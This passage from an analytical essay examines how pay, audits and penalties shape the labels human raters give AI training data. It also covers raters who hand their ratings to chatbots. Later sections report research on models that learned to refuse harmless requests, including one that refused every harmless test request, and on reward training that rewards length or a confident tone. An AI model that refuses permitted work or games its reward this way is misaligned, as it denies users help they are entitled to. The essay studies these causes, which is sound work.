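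The earlier worked example shows why the second kind of deal can be harder to prevent. There, a bonus of 0.5 kept the supervisor from hiding proof, because the proof lowered the worker's wage by 1 and half of any bribe was lost. Now suppose that monitoring costs the supervisor $m$, and finds proof with probability $q$ when the worker's cost is 0. Such a worker expects monitoring to lower their wage by $q$ on average and will pay up to $q$ to prevent it, of which $q/2$ reaches the supervisor. The supervisor also saves $m$. A bonus $b$ for proof keeps the supervisor monitoring only if

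$$qb - m \;\geq\; \frac{q}{2}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad b \;\geq\; \frac12 + \frac{m}{q}$$

If monitoring costs 0.06 and finds proof 60% of the time, the bonus has to rise from 0.5 to 0.6. If it costs 0.15 and finds proof only 30% of the time, the bonus has to rise to 1.

This simplifies Bac and Kucuksenel's model but agrees with two of their results. The owner prevents the earlier deal by widening the gap between the supervisor's pay for a report with evidence and for an empty one. The owner can ignore the problem if monitoring is likely to produce information at low cost, which here means $m/q$ is small. Açıkgöz's later master's thesis, *Incentive Design in Three Level Hierarchies Under Moral Hazard* (2018), adds the same kind of deal to a hierarchy in which the worker's effort is hidden.

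A rater receives no bribe, so the bonus only has to cover $m/q$, which came to $8 in the earlier ibuprofen example.

### When a check is worth the rater's time

Many raters get no bonus for finding errors but risk a penalty if an audit shows that they approved a bad answer. Let $c$ be the cost of checking, $a$ the chance of an audit, $f$ the chance that the answer is flawed and $P$ the penalty for approving a flawed answer. A rater who cares only about money checks if

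$$c < a \times f \times P$$

Suppose a check takes ten minutes and the rater's time is worth $20 an hour, so the check costs $3.33. The developer audits 5% of labels, 20% of answers are flawed, and the penalty for being caught approving a flawed answer is $50. The expected penalty for approving without checking is then 0.05 × 0.2 × $50, or $0.50. The rater doesn't check, and would only do so if a check took less than 90 seconds.

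| Change from the starting case | Expected penalty | Longest check worth doing |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.50 | 90 seconds |
| Developer audits 20% of labels | $2.00 | 6 minutes |
| Penalty is $200 | $2.00 | 6 minutes |
| Only 2% of answers are flawed | $0.05 | 9 seconds |

To make a ten-minute check worth the rater's time, the developer would have to audit a third of all labels or raise the penalty to $333, nearly 17 hours' pay. The required penalty rises as the model improves, because there are fewer flaws to find. At a flaw rate of 2%, it would be $3,333.

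The rater decides whether to check based on their own estimate of $f$. If an answer looks so professional that the rater puts the chance of a flaw at 5%, the expected penalty falls to 12.5 cents and even a half-minute check isn't worth doing, though the real flaw rate may still be 20%.

The calculation leaves out raters' pride in their work, which makes some of them check anyway. The penalty $P$ is also large enough to justify the ten minutes for a rater who earns $800 a week and might lose the job over one bad label, as Victoria's fellow contractors feared. But a developer that dismissed people for a single error would also lose careful raters, who sometimes make mistakes.

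### Flaws that the rater has already found

Some rating tasks require an explanation for a rejection but not for an approval. Once a rater has found the ibuprofen error, the time spent checking can't be recovered, so the rater compares the value of the time needed to explain the error, $j$, with the expected penalty for not reporting it. If 5% of ratings are audited and the penalty is $50, the expected penalty is $2.50, which the rater earns in seven and a half minutes. It is therefore worth writing an explanation that takes five minutes, but if it would take ten, the rater does better to leave the error unreported.

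A rater who sees this coming has less reason to check in the first place. The condition for checking becomes

$$c < f \times (aP - j)$$

If the explanation takes five minutes, $j$ is $1.67 and the right-hand side is 0.2 × ($2.50 − $1.67), or about 17 cents, so the longest check worth doing falls from 90 seconds to 30.

The developer could also ask raters to explain their approvals, so that approving an answer takes as much work as rejecting it. This would only help if approvals took as long to explain as rejections. A rater can write "clear and accurate" about almost any answer, but a rejection based on a drug interaction needs a specific explanation.

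### An experiment on the cost of flagging errors

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether people report fewer errors when reporting one takes more work. Their 2,784 participants each looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, such as a company's direct emissions in 2020, and participants had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the values by hand, which let them control where the errors were.

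They randomly varied three features of the task:

- Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they flagged one as wrong. The others only had to flag it.
- The first three values were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half of the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of the £1.95 payment, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

The researchers then measured accuracy on the remaining seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

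Participants who had to enter corrections flagged fewer values, so they accepted more wrong values and rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others (p = 0.028). When Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they spent, the difference in accuracy disappeared but the drop in flags remained. They describe the tendency to underreport errors to save work as weak.

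The abstract of *Bias in the Loop* emphasises that people accepted more incorrect suggestions when rejecting one meant looking for the correct value. The idea of saved effort predicts this, but the extra step didn't make participants less accurate overall. Their unadjusted accuracy was slightly higher, so they must have avoided more false alarms than they let through additional errors. This may be because someone who suspects an error and searches the table for the correct value can discover that the AI's value was right. Asking raters to explain rejections could therefore prevent careless rejections as well as justified ones.

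Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether the values are correct and another fix the flagged ones. In the ibuprofen case, the first rater would only have to mark the answer as suspicious, which would reduce $j$ to almost nothing. The developer would still have to pay someone to document the error.

The bonus had no consistent effect. It gave a participant with average prospects a one-in-ten chance of £0.75, an expected 7.5 pence for about nine minutes of work on the tables. Beck and colleagues accept that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, but they think many participants were already doing their best. The errors participants missed support this second explanation. They caught 82% of misspelt values and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as a valid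 figure.

The accuracy of the first three values also made no difference to later judgements. Attitudes towards AI, measured a week earlier in a separate survey, predicted performance better than any other factor. Participants who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors. This result is less secure than the experimental ones, because the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random and fewer than half of the participants had completed the survey.

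Extracting a number from a table is quite different from comparing two chatbot answers. The number has one correct value, usually in the table, and participants needed less than a minute per table on average. A rater comparing two answers can choose either one with the same effort. The experiment supports the part of the argument about rejections that need extra work, but it doesn't test whether raters choose an answer because it saves them a check. It also had no group that worked without AI suggestions.

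### Longer, tidier and more confident answers

If answers win approval by saving raters the work of checking them, raters should favour features that make checking seem unnecessary, such as length, neat formatting and a confident tone. There is evidence for some of these preferences in recent studies, though most weren't designed to explain them.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark that compares AI judges with people in several languages, reports that people preferred the longer of two answers most often in Hindi, where it won 85.6% of comparisons for relevance. The longer answer may deserve to win, because it has more room to address the question. *JudgmentBench*, which tested evaluations of legal work, makes the same point about law, where quality often lies in edge cases and detail.

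The evidence on presentation comes from a study that kept accuracy roughly equal. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants read comments on ableist language by a human annotator and by an AI. Judging sentence by sentence, they agreed with each about equally often. Overall, 43.9% preferred the AI, 23.4% preferred the human, and the rest had no preference. The paper attributes the difference to style and structure. The study didn't vary formatting separately, so something else about the AI's comments could explain the preference.

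Raters also miss factual errors when the answers they compare are similar in style. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a set of paired answers in which the researchers inserted one to three wrong facts into one answer and tried to leave the style unchanged. On average, three human annotators called 18% of the pairs a tie. Otherwise, they picked the more accurate answer 76.83% of the time, so the answer with the added errors won about 19% of all judgements. Counting ties, a model would not have been penalized for those errors in more than a third of judgements. Some of the wrong names and dates were hard to spot, and the figures don't show how many of them the annotators tried to look up.

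Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence about confident tone in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a small language model with 3 billion parameters to score well on a public reward model, and in some runs subtracted reward for every extra word fragment. The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

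This complicates the idea of correcting a preference for length by subtracting a penalty. Lamparth and colleagues explain the problem with a simple case in which the reward is the sum of an answer's length, its confidence and its true quality, each measured in standard deviations. If the developer removes the reward for length, the averages of the other two change by

$$\text{confidence: } -\frac{\rho_c}{\lambda} \qquad\qquad \text{quality: } -\frac{\rho_q}{\lambda}$$

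where $\rho_c$ and $\rho_q$ are their correlations with length in the original model's outputs, and $\lambda$ is again the penalty for straying from that model. Suppose confident answers tend to be short, with $\rho_c$ at −0.3, and longer answers tend to be better, with $\rho_q$ at 0.3. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, removing the reward for length raises confidence by 0.6 standard deviations and lowers quality by the same amount.

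To detect this, a developer has to train a model on the corrected reward and examine its outputs. Lamparth and colleagues prove that testing the corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers can give identical results whether the correction worked, moved the problem elsewhere or went too far. None of the 30 published correction methods they reviewed came with the evidence needed to show that it had worked.

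Their experiment doesn't show that raters reward confidence because it saves them effort. But if raters do use several signs to decide that an answer needs no checking, removing the reward for one sign leaves the others, and raters still have the same reason to rely on them.

### Do raters skim long answers?

Long answers take longer to read, so a preference for them is compatible with the idea of saved effort only if raters skim. A rater can see that an answer is long without reading it, and may take the length as a sign of thorough work.

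de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, measured how much raters read. They hired 300 people on Prolific and paid each $3 to complete a tutorial and compare ten pairs of chatbot answers. The text on the screen was blurred, and participants had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs.

Participants often decided before they finished reading. They rarely skipped words at the start of an answer but skipped more towards the end. On average they skipped 15.6 words in the answer they chose and 21.7 in the one they rejected. The answers averaged only about 140 words, and longer ones may lead to more skipping.

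A rough calculation suggests why. These participants took about a third of a second per word, partly because the mouse slowed them down. Reading 300 extra words at that speed takes 100 seconds, worth about 55 cents at $20 an hour. The expected penalty for missing a flaw in the earlier example was 50 cents, so a rater who cared only about money wouldn't read the extra words. The model would then lose less reward for an error near the end of a long answer than for the same error in the first line.

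But participants in the study went back to their chosen answer in 38.4% of cases and to the rejected one in 25.4%. This is evidence against the simplest version of the idea, because raters who saved effort by approving answers should have looked less carefully at the ones they chose. The participants seem to have saved effort by giving up early on an answer they disliked. De Langis and colleagues suggest that people often recognise the weaker answer quickly.

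The reading data are inconclusive because someone can read an answer twice without checking it. A participant could read all of answer B about ibuprofen carefully, find it clear and friendly, and never look up the drug. The study tracked reading on the page but not searches elsewhere. It also paid everyone the same way, so it doesn't show whether people skip more when paid per item.

Raters who read more of the text didn't agree more often. Average coverage was 58% for pairs of raters who agreed and 57% for pairs who disagreed. De Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming doesn't necessarily make labels worse. That may be true for these prompts, which came from an older collection of everyday questions, but agreement is a poor test of label quality because raters can take the same shortcut. The researchers suggest adding comprehension questions about the later parts of the answers, which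 would give raters a direct reason to read those parts.

### Saved effort, persuasion and liking

Raters might prefer a long, tidy answer for reasons other than saving effort. Its length and tidiness might convince them it is right, even after they have checked it as well as they can, or they might like it, as a user would.

Results from AI judges give one reason to doubt that saving effort explains raters' preference for longer answers. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 percentage points more than people did, and Llama-3.3-70B by 9.9, though neither model is paid or gains anything by finishing early. But both learned from human writing and probably from human ratings, so they could have picked up a preference that began with hurried people. Two other judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured length slightly less than people did.

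The three explanations predict different responses to changes in the rating task:

| Change | If approval saves effort | If the answer persuades | If raters like the style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay raters for all the time they spend checking | Preference weakens | Little change | Little change |
| Make a rejection as quick as an approval | Preference weakens | Little change | Little change |
| Show raters any errors in both answers | Flawed answers lose their advantage | Flawed answers lose their advantage | Some of the preference remains |

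Beck and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the second row, and found that the amount of work affected verdicts. Wen and colleagues' results suggest persuasion, because their timed evaluators made more mistakes after RLHF without spending less time. Participants may have preferred the AI's comments on ableist language because they liked them more, since they agreed with the content of both about equally. The preference could also reflect a harmless saving of effort, because the paper suggests that the AI's comments were easier to interpret.

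More than one explanation can be true of the same rater. A confident tone could persuade a rater that an error is unlikely, which makes checking seem less worthwhile and saves the rater effort. Paying raters for time spent checking would then reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

Researchers also need to separate all three explanations from real differences in quality. *JudgmentBench* has a useful design for this. It regenerated the worse output in each of 300 pairs to reverse the length difference, then had returning annotators judge the new pairs. If people prefer whichever output is longer, their choices should change, but if they are responding to quality, most choices should stay the same.

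Combining that design with a change in pay would test the effort explanation directly. The developer could give two groups of raters the same comparisons, pay one group per item and the other for all the time they spend, and record how often each group prefers the longer of two equally accurate answers. Detecting a fall from 60% to 55% would take about 1,500 comparisons per group, and more if raters differ a lot. At $1 to $2 per comparison, this would cost $3,000 to $6,000, plus pay for any extra time the second group spends checking.

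### Easy to check, or apparently not worth checking

An output can save a rater effort by making a check quicker, which lowers $c$ in the formula for checking, or by making a check seem unnecessary, which lowers the rater's estimate of $f$. Only the second is bad for the developer.

Suppose answer A about ibuprofen links to the drug leaflet and quotes the relevant sentence. Confirming it takes one minute instead of ten and costs the rater 33 cents. This is less than the expected penalty of 50 cents, so the rater checks. Answer B has no source but is confident and neatly formatted, and the rater guesses that such answers are wrong only 5% of the time. This lowers the expected penalty to 12.5 cents, so the rater approves B without checking. Each answer saves the rater about nine or ten minutes, but the developer gets a verified label only for A.

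Raters who respond this way could teach a model to give answers that are hard to check. Suppose they approve or reject one answer at a time, and a fifth of answers are flawed, whether or not they cite a source. Raters check the answers that cite a source, because this is quick, and approve 80% of them. Answers without a source would take ten minutes each to check, so raters approve them all unchecked. Training on these verdicts would therefore make sources less common.

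An answer with a source might do better in side-by-side comparisons, because a rater who has confirmed one answer and not the other has a good reason to choose the confirmed one. If raters reason like this, the answer with a source wins whenever it is correct, which is 80% of the time in this example. But if they are impressed mainly by fluent writing, a confirmed answer may still lose to a better-written one that nobody checked.

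A developer could tell raters to reject factual answers that don't give a source, an omission that takes only seconds to notice. This would reward the model for including any source, even a bad one. Raters who don't open the link would take it, like confident wording, as a sign that the answer needs no check. A program can at least confirm that the linked page exists and contains the quoted sentence, leaving the rater to judge whether the sentence supports the answer.

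The developer can also make checks quicker without changing the model, for instance by giving raters a search tool that finds the relevant passage. In the ibuprofen example, cutting the check from ten minutes to one is enough to get the rater to do it. If the check still took ten minutes, the developer would have to raise the penalty from $50 to $333 to get the same result, and raters would bear the extra risk.

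## Safety labels when missed harm is punished more than false alarms

A heavier penalty for approving bad answers can make raters check more carefully, but raters can also avoid the penalty by rejecting anything doubtful. This matters most for safety labels. In the simplest version, a rater flags a request as harmful or passes it as harmless, and the developer trains the model to refuse requests like the flagged ones. The rater can miss a harmful request or raise a false alarm about a harmless one, and the developer may penalize these errors differently.

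For example, a user asks how much ibuprofen is dangerous. Most people who ask this probably want to avoid an accident, but a few may intend to harm themselves. The rater can't tell which kind of user wrote the request and has to judge it by how likely harm is.

### The penalty threshold

Let $q$ be the chance that a request is harmful, $M$ the penalty for a miss and $F$ the penalty for a false alarm. Passing the request costs the rater $qM$ on average, and flagging it costs $(1-q)F$. A rater who cares only about penalties flags it if

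$$qM > (1-q)F, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If misses and false alarms carry equal penalties, a rater who wants to minimize the average penalty flags anything with more than a 50% chance of being harmful. If the penalty is 9 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, the threshold drops to 10%. Suppose the rater thinks a question about ibuprofen has a 20% chance of being harmful. The average penalty is 1.8 for passing it and 0.8 for flagging it, so the rater flags it despite believing it is probably harmless.

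The formula holds only if the developer is equally likely to discover both kinds of error. Otherwise, each penalty must be multiplied by the chance that the error is discovered. Suppose the penalties are equal, but the developer finds half of all misses and only 5% of false alarms. The threshold is then 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. A developer that investigates harmful outputs thoroughly and rarely reviews refusals could therefore make raters very cautious, even if its contracts penalize both errors equally.

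Raising the penalty for a miss also does little to encourage checking, because the rater can always flag the request instead. Even a check that settles the matter saves the rater at most

$$\frac{MF}{M+F}$$

in expected penalties if the developer audits every label. With penalties of $9 and $1, this is 90 cents. If the developer audits 5% of labels, it is 4.5 cents, or about eight seconds of work at $20 an hour. Raising the penalty for a miss to $900 would increase this to only about nine seconds. Penalties of $5 for each error would justify up to 22 seconds.

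### A batch of borderline requests

An invented batch of 1,000 requests shows how many harmless ones get flagged. The rater correctly judges the chance that a request in each row is harmful, but can't tell which requests in the row are harmful.

| Chance of harm | Requests | Harmful | Harmless | Equal penalties | Penalties of 9 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 20 | 380 | Pass | Pass |
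| 20% | 300 | 60 | 240 | Pass | Flag |
| 40% | 200 | 80 | 120 | Pass | Flag |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 | Flag | Flag |

With equal penalties for misses and false alarms, the rater flags 100 requests, of which 20 are harmless, and misses 160 harmful ones. With a penalty of 9 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, the rater misses only 20 harmful requests but flags 600 requests, of which 380 are harmless, or half of all the harmless requests in the batch.

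Raters who knew more would raise fewer false alarms, even under the same penalties. If the rater could tell which requests in the 20% row were harmful, there would be 240 fewer false alarms and no additional misses. But many raters lack the training they need. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks they were not adequately trained for.

A model trained on these labels can't learn how unsure the rater was, because the ibuprofen question gets the same label as a request that is harmful four times out of five. Suppose raters then compare a refusal with a helpful answer to such questions, and 95% choose the refusal because of the penalties. The reward gap between the two responses is about 2.94. If the model refused 10% of these questions before training and $\lambda$ is 0.5, it refuses about 98% after training, although 80% of the people asking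 mean no harm. If missed harm and false alarms were penalized equally, 95% of raters might choose the helpful answer, and refusals would almost disappear.

The developer could avoid this loss of information by asking raters for the probability of harm and setting the threshold itself. On requests with a known answer, it could use the quadratic payment from peer prediction, scoring raters against that answer instead of a colleague's label. A rater who believes the probability is 20% would then expect to earn the most by reporting 20%. If the developer later wanted a less cautious model, it could change the threshold without buying new labels.

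### Caution the developer wants, and defensive labelling

A low threshold is right if a miss really is much worse for the developer than a false alarm. The table shows the developer's total loss from the batch, counting each false alarm as a loss of 1.

| How much worse a miss really is | Loss with a 50% threshold | Loss with a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 180 | 400 |
| Twice as bad | 340 | 420 |
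| Nine times as bad | 1,460 | 560 |

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should accept all 380 false alarms, and a rater who flags the ibuprofen question is doing the job properly. If a miss is only twice as bad, the same flag is defensive labelling, which protects the rater from a penalty but gives the developer worse labels. The lower of the two thresholds is better for the developer only when a miss is more than about 2.6 times as bad.

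Raters' penalties could differ from the developer's losses. A vendor might penalize its raters heavily for misses because one shocking miss could lose it a client, while needless refusals mostly hurt users. The developer might also build in the same caution twice. If its written policy already tells raters to treat doubtful requests as harmful, a heavier penalty for misses will make them flag requests that even the policy would allow.

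A single pair of penalties is also unlikely to suit every subject. Missing a request for help with a weapon could be thousands of times worse than a needless refusal, while missing a request for a rude joke might hardly matter. If a developer sets its penalties with weapons in mind, raters will label jokes defensively too.

### Quality scores in content moderation

Content moderators make similar decisions about social media posts. *The Trauma Floor* (Newton, 2019) draws on interviews with a dozen current and former moderators who reviewed Facebook posts at Cognizant, a contractor in Phoenix. One of them made about 1,500 decisions a week, spending less than 30 seconds on each. Auditors checked 50 or 60 of these, and a moderator whose accuracy fell below 95% risked losing the job. The site's overall score was about 92%. SiliconANGLE's *Facebook content moderators describe the total depravity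 of their jobs* (2019) reports a target of 98% at Cognizant's Tampa site.

Luck has a large effect on the score because reviewers audit so few decisions. If they check 55 a week, a moderator who is right 97% of the time will score below 95% in about 23% of weeks and below 98% in about half.

These scores put moderators under heavy pressure, but they don't obviously encourage over-flagging. Newton describes no extra penalty for leaving a harmful post up. The scoring may even favour leaving posts up, because a moderator who correctly removes a post but selects the wrong reason still gets an error. If moderators choose the right reason 80% of the time, removing a post is more likely to be scored correct than leaving it up only when the chance of a violation exceeds 1/1.8, or about 56%.

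Users also make some errors easier to discover than others. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, notes that appeals are an easy way to find false positives, such as wrongly removed posts. Users can report harmful posts that were left up, but someone has to come across the post and take the trouble to report it.

Companies' public figures can also favour one kind of accuracy. Platforms typically report precision, the share of their removals that were correct, according to *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper by Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) of Meta. As evidence of accuracy, TikTok reports that it restored fewer than 5% of the videos it had removed between October and December 2025. This figure leaves out harmful videos that TikTok never removed and wrongly removed ones that nobody successfully appealed.

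Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison show that such records can still set lower limits on errors. Successful appeals give a minimum number of wrongful removals, and reports that lead to a removal give a minimum number of misses. In their example, a platform removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 removals on appeal. If it aimed to keep wrongful removals to at most 3%, it exceeded that limit unless more than 36% of the reversals were not real admissions of error.

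In the invented batch, labels made with equal penalties have a precision of 80% but catch a third of harmful requests. With a penalty of 9 for missed harm and 1 for a false alarm, precision drops to 37% and the share caught rises to 92%. A vendor would therefore encourage its raters to flag less if it were paid for precision, and more if it were paid for catching harm.

When a moderator removes a post, the person who wrote it can appeal, and a reviewer may trace the error to the moderator's decision. A chatbot user who gets a needless refusal has no similar way to trace it to the rater who labelled the training data, perhaps months earlier. False alarms are therefore probably harder to discover in safety labels than in moderation, which would lower raters' threshold for labelling something harmful.

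### What happened when doctors faced less liability

Evidence from medicine shows more directly that changing the penalty for one kind of error can change professionals' decisions. An American doctor who misses a serious condition may face a lawsuit, while insurance covers most of the cost of an unnecessary test. Defensive medicine is precautionary care with little expected benefit that protects the doctor from legal trouble.

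Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, studied elderly Medicare patients treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. They compared trends in states whose malpractice reforms directly limited liability, for example by capping damages, with trends in other states. These reforms reduced hospital spending by 5 to 9% without substantial effects on deaths or complications.

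Kessler's later summary, *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice* (1999), adds that the effect was larger for patients with less severe heart disease. Treatment decisions for these patients may have been less clear-cut, leaving more room for defensive care. Reforms that limited liability indirectly had no substantial effect on spending. The extra treatment caused by liability pressure cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived a year.

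Doctors responded even though the penalties were poorly targeted. Kessler cites research finding that only one in 15 patients injured by negligence received compensation, and that five sixths of the compensated cases showed no evidence of negligence. Insurance also paid most of the damages, but doctors still had to spend time and emotional energy defending themselves. Kessler and McClellan's later estimates suggest that cutting the burden of legal defence by a quarter would reduce the intensity of treatment by about 6%.

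Raters may also respond to the burden of defending their decisions. In content moderation, disputes with quality-control reviewers took up time and attention, according to Barrett's *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (2020), a report from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. A rater who expects an argument over every missed flag, but none over a false alarm, faces unequal penalties even if both errors count equally in the official score.

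Later work on defensive medicine broadly supports the idea but leaves its scale uncertain. USC Schaeffer's *Why Do So Many Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* reports that 60 to 90% of US physicians say they practise it, and that physicians who spent more in one year were substantially less likely to be sued the next. Other differences between the doctors or their patients might explain part of this correlation.

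Critics object to applying the 5 to 9% figure to the whole health system. Decof's *The Truth About Defensive Medicine*, an advocacy paper, points out that the figure comes from a small group of heart patients. The objection is reasonable regarding the size of the effect, and Kessler left open how widely the results would apply, though he cites a 1999 study of caesarean sections as evidence that younger patients also receive defensive care. All of this research compares states or doctors without random assignment, so it is weaker evidence than the Gujarat audit trial.

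The finding that patients did no worse may not carry over to safety labels. In the invented batch, raising the threshold from 1% to 10% avoids 380 false alarms but adds 20 misses, or 19 false alarms avoided per added miss. Raising it again from 10% to 50% avoids another 360 false alarms but adds 140 misses, or about 2.6 per added miss. Reducing a penalty does little harm to safety only if raters were extremely cautious to begin with. Extra medical tests can also reveal something useful, whereas a false alarm gives the developer wrong information.

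### What OpenAI found about over-refusal

Over-refusal is a model's refusal of harmless requests. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe how it arose in training at OpenAI. They warn that safety data can make a model overly cautious or judgemental if raters aren't given precise instructions.

One experiment compared three versions of a model. The first learned only from ratings of helpfulness. The second also learned from human raters, who scored the safety of four answers to each request from 1 to 7. These raters had worked with similar prompts and instructions for several months. For the third version, a language model checked each answer against simple yes-or-no questions, such as whether it refused or criticised the user, and a formula turned the results into an extra reward.

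Researchers on the team then judged the outputs without knowing which version had written them.

| Training | Outputs without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The version trained on human safety ratings was the safest but refused about 15% of harmless requests. The difference between it and the version with rule-based rewards was smaller on XSTest, a public set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). It refused 4.5% of these questions, compared with 0.5% for the rule-based version.

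Mu and colleagues prefer the rule-based version because it has the best combined score, which weights safety and answering harmless requests equally. A different weighting could favor the version with human ratings. If the percentages are compared directly, that version is better once an unsafe output counts as more than about 4.5 times as bad as a needless refusal. This threshold depends on how many of the requests are harmful, and it would be much higher for a chatbot with mostly harmless users.

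These figures are for models from 2024, so they are weak evidence of how often current models refuse harmless requests. They are more useful as evidence of what causes such refusals.

### Other causes of over-refusal

An earlier run of the same project shows that a model can learn to refuse too much even when each label is correct. After the first round of training with human safety data, the model refused every harmless request in the test set. Mu and colleagues traced this to which answers raters had compared. Only a third of the data on harmless requests included a low-ranked answer, so the reward model was trained on three times as many high-ranked refusals as low-ranked ones.

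The safety data made up only about 1% of the reward model's data, but the imbalance in it was enough to cause the problem. The researchers corrected it by adding a refusal as a bad answer to every harmless request, and then trained the version in the table. The original instructions had asked raters for varied answers without specifying how many harmless requests should have a refusal among them, and a larger penalty for either error wouldn't have fixed that.

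Vague instructions can also lead raters to rely on their own biases, according to Mu and colleagues. For example, when ranking answers to users who mentioned self-harm, some raters preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't have helped people in other regions.

The mix of requests in the final stage of training also affects how cautious a model becomes. When the researchers increased the share of requests that the model should refuse, the model became safer but refused more harmless ones. Developers can therefore make a model too cautious after the raters have finished their work.

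Replacing paid raters with an automatic grader removes the fear of penalties, but it can still lead to over-refusal. Mu and colleagues tested language models of four sizes as graders. On a set of answers labelled by the researchers, the smallest got about 44% of the yes-or-no questions right and the largest about 94%. Models trained with the smaller graders refused more harmless requests.

Mu and colleagues compared sources of training data rather than ways of paying raters, so their results can't show whether penalties contributed to the 15% refusal rate. The moderation and malpractice evidence doesn't involve training a model. The claim that unequal penalties lead to a model that refuses too often is therefore still an inference from the threshold rule.

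A developer could test whether unequal penalties make models refuse more harmless requests by giving two groups of raters the same requests to label. One group would face equal penalties for both errors, and the other a penalty of 9 for missing harm and 1 for a false alarm. The developer would then train a model on each group's labels and compare how often the two models refuse harmless requests. To distinguish defensive labelling from the effect of vague instructions, it could also ask both groups to estimate the chance of harm, with no penalty attached. Defensive raters would flag requests they considered probably harmless, while raters misled by the instructions would give high estimates for the requests they flagged.

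### Distressing work and raters' judgement

Safety raters may also read disturbing material for hours. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) surveyed 19 US content moderators, who spent an average of 4.7 hours a day on potentially distressing images. Almost 90% had moderated material showing child abuse.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that this kind of strain changes which answers raters prefer. They suggest it could affect preference data when strained raters move from safety labelling to comparing chatbot answers, or when the comparisons themselves involve violence, abuse or self-harm.

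The hypothesis is that strained raters will favour answers that acknowledge the user's feelings immediately, agree without conditions and take longer to suggest other help. It predicts that models trained on these ratings will respond to borderline messages, such as a user's mention of suicidal thoughts, with support more often than with a standard refusal, so it doesn't predict over-refusal.

Nobody has yet shown that this happens. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and much less from preference comparisons. The evidence also shows only strain, not any resulting change in labels. Newton reports that some moderators in Phoenix came to believe the conspiracy theories they were reviewing, which suggests that repeated exposure can affect judgement. But these are a few people's accounts, and believing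 a false claim is different from preferring a comforting answer.

A developer could use its own records to check one of the hypothesis's predictions, that raters' preference for unconditionally supportive answers grows as they see more distressing content. The developer would have to account for changes in the topics, instructions and models being rated. If the preference still stayed stable, the hypothesis would be weaker.

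Distress and unequal penalties could also hide each other's effects. On a message about suicidal thoughts, a heavy penalty for missed harm would push raters towards refusal, while distress, if the hypothesis is right, would push them towards emotional support. The model could end up with an ordinary refusal rate even though both had distorted its training data. To detect this, the developer would have to compare labels from raters who face different penalties and have had different amounts of exposure to distressing content.

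## Raters who use a model to do the rating

A rater can also paste both answers into a chatbot and submit whichever one it picks, so the developer gets a language model's judgement after paying for a person's.

### Why checks make delegation attractive

At $1 per comparison, a rater who spends a minute asking a chatbot about the ibuprofen answers earns $60 an hour, eight times as much as one who takes eight minutes to check them. Guessing is even quicker, so a rater whose work nobody checks has little reason to use a chatbot.

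When a developer checks raters' work, copying a chatbot can pay better than guessing. Suppose the developer hides 20 check items and pays a bonus for getting at least 15 right, and a chatbot is right on 90% of such items. A rater who guesses has a 2% chance of earning the bonus, while one who copies the chatbot has a 99% chance. Chatbots can also explain a rejection in seconds and finish well within a five-minute limit. Several remedies for careless rating could therefore push raters from guessing to using a chatbot, though this conclusion is an inference from the pay rules.

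In Tirole's three-tier hierarchy, the supervisor is useful because they can learn something about the worker that the owner can't. A rater who copies a chatbot's verdict isn't useful in this way, because the developer could have asked the chatbot directly. The verdict also comes from a system like the one being judged, and possibly from the same one. For example, the Google raters whose managers reportedly told them to ask Gemini may have used it to judge Gemini's own answers.

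### Estimates from crowd work and surveys

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made the first well-known estimate in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise a medical abstract, a task they expected to take about four minutes. To identify summaries written with ChatGPT, they trained a classifier on older human summaries and new ones from ChatGPT. They compared its labels with records of what workers had typed and pasted. The classifier labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

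A month later, a larger team repeated the task on Prolific. The newest figures come from *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), which ran a five-minute survey about drones on both platforms. It flagged people who admitted using AI, who both copied survey text and pasted in outside text, or who pasted something for every written answer.

| Platform and date | Task | Sample | Estimated AI use |
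|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, June 2023 | Summary | 46 summaries | 33–46% |
| Prolific, July 2023 | Summary | 168 people | 33–35% |
| Prolific, July–August 2025 | Survey | 50 people | 8% |
| Mechanical Turk, July–August 2025 | Survey | 49 people | 84% |

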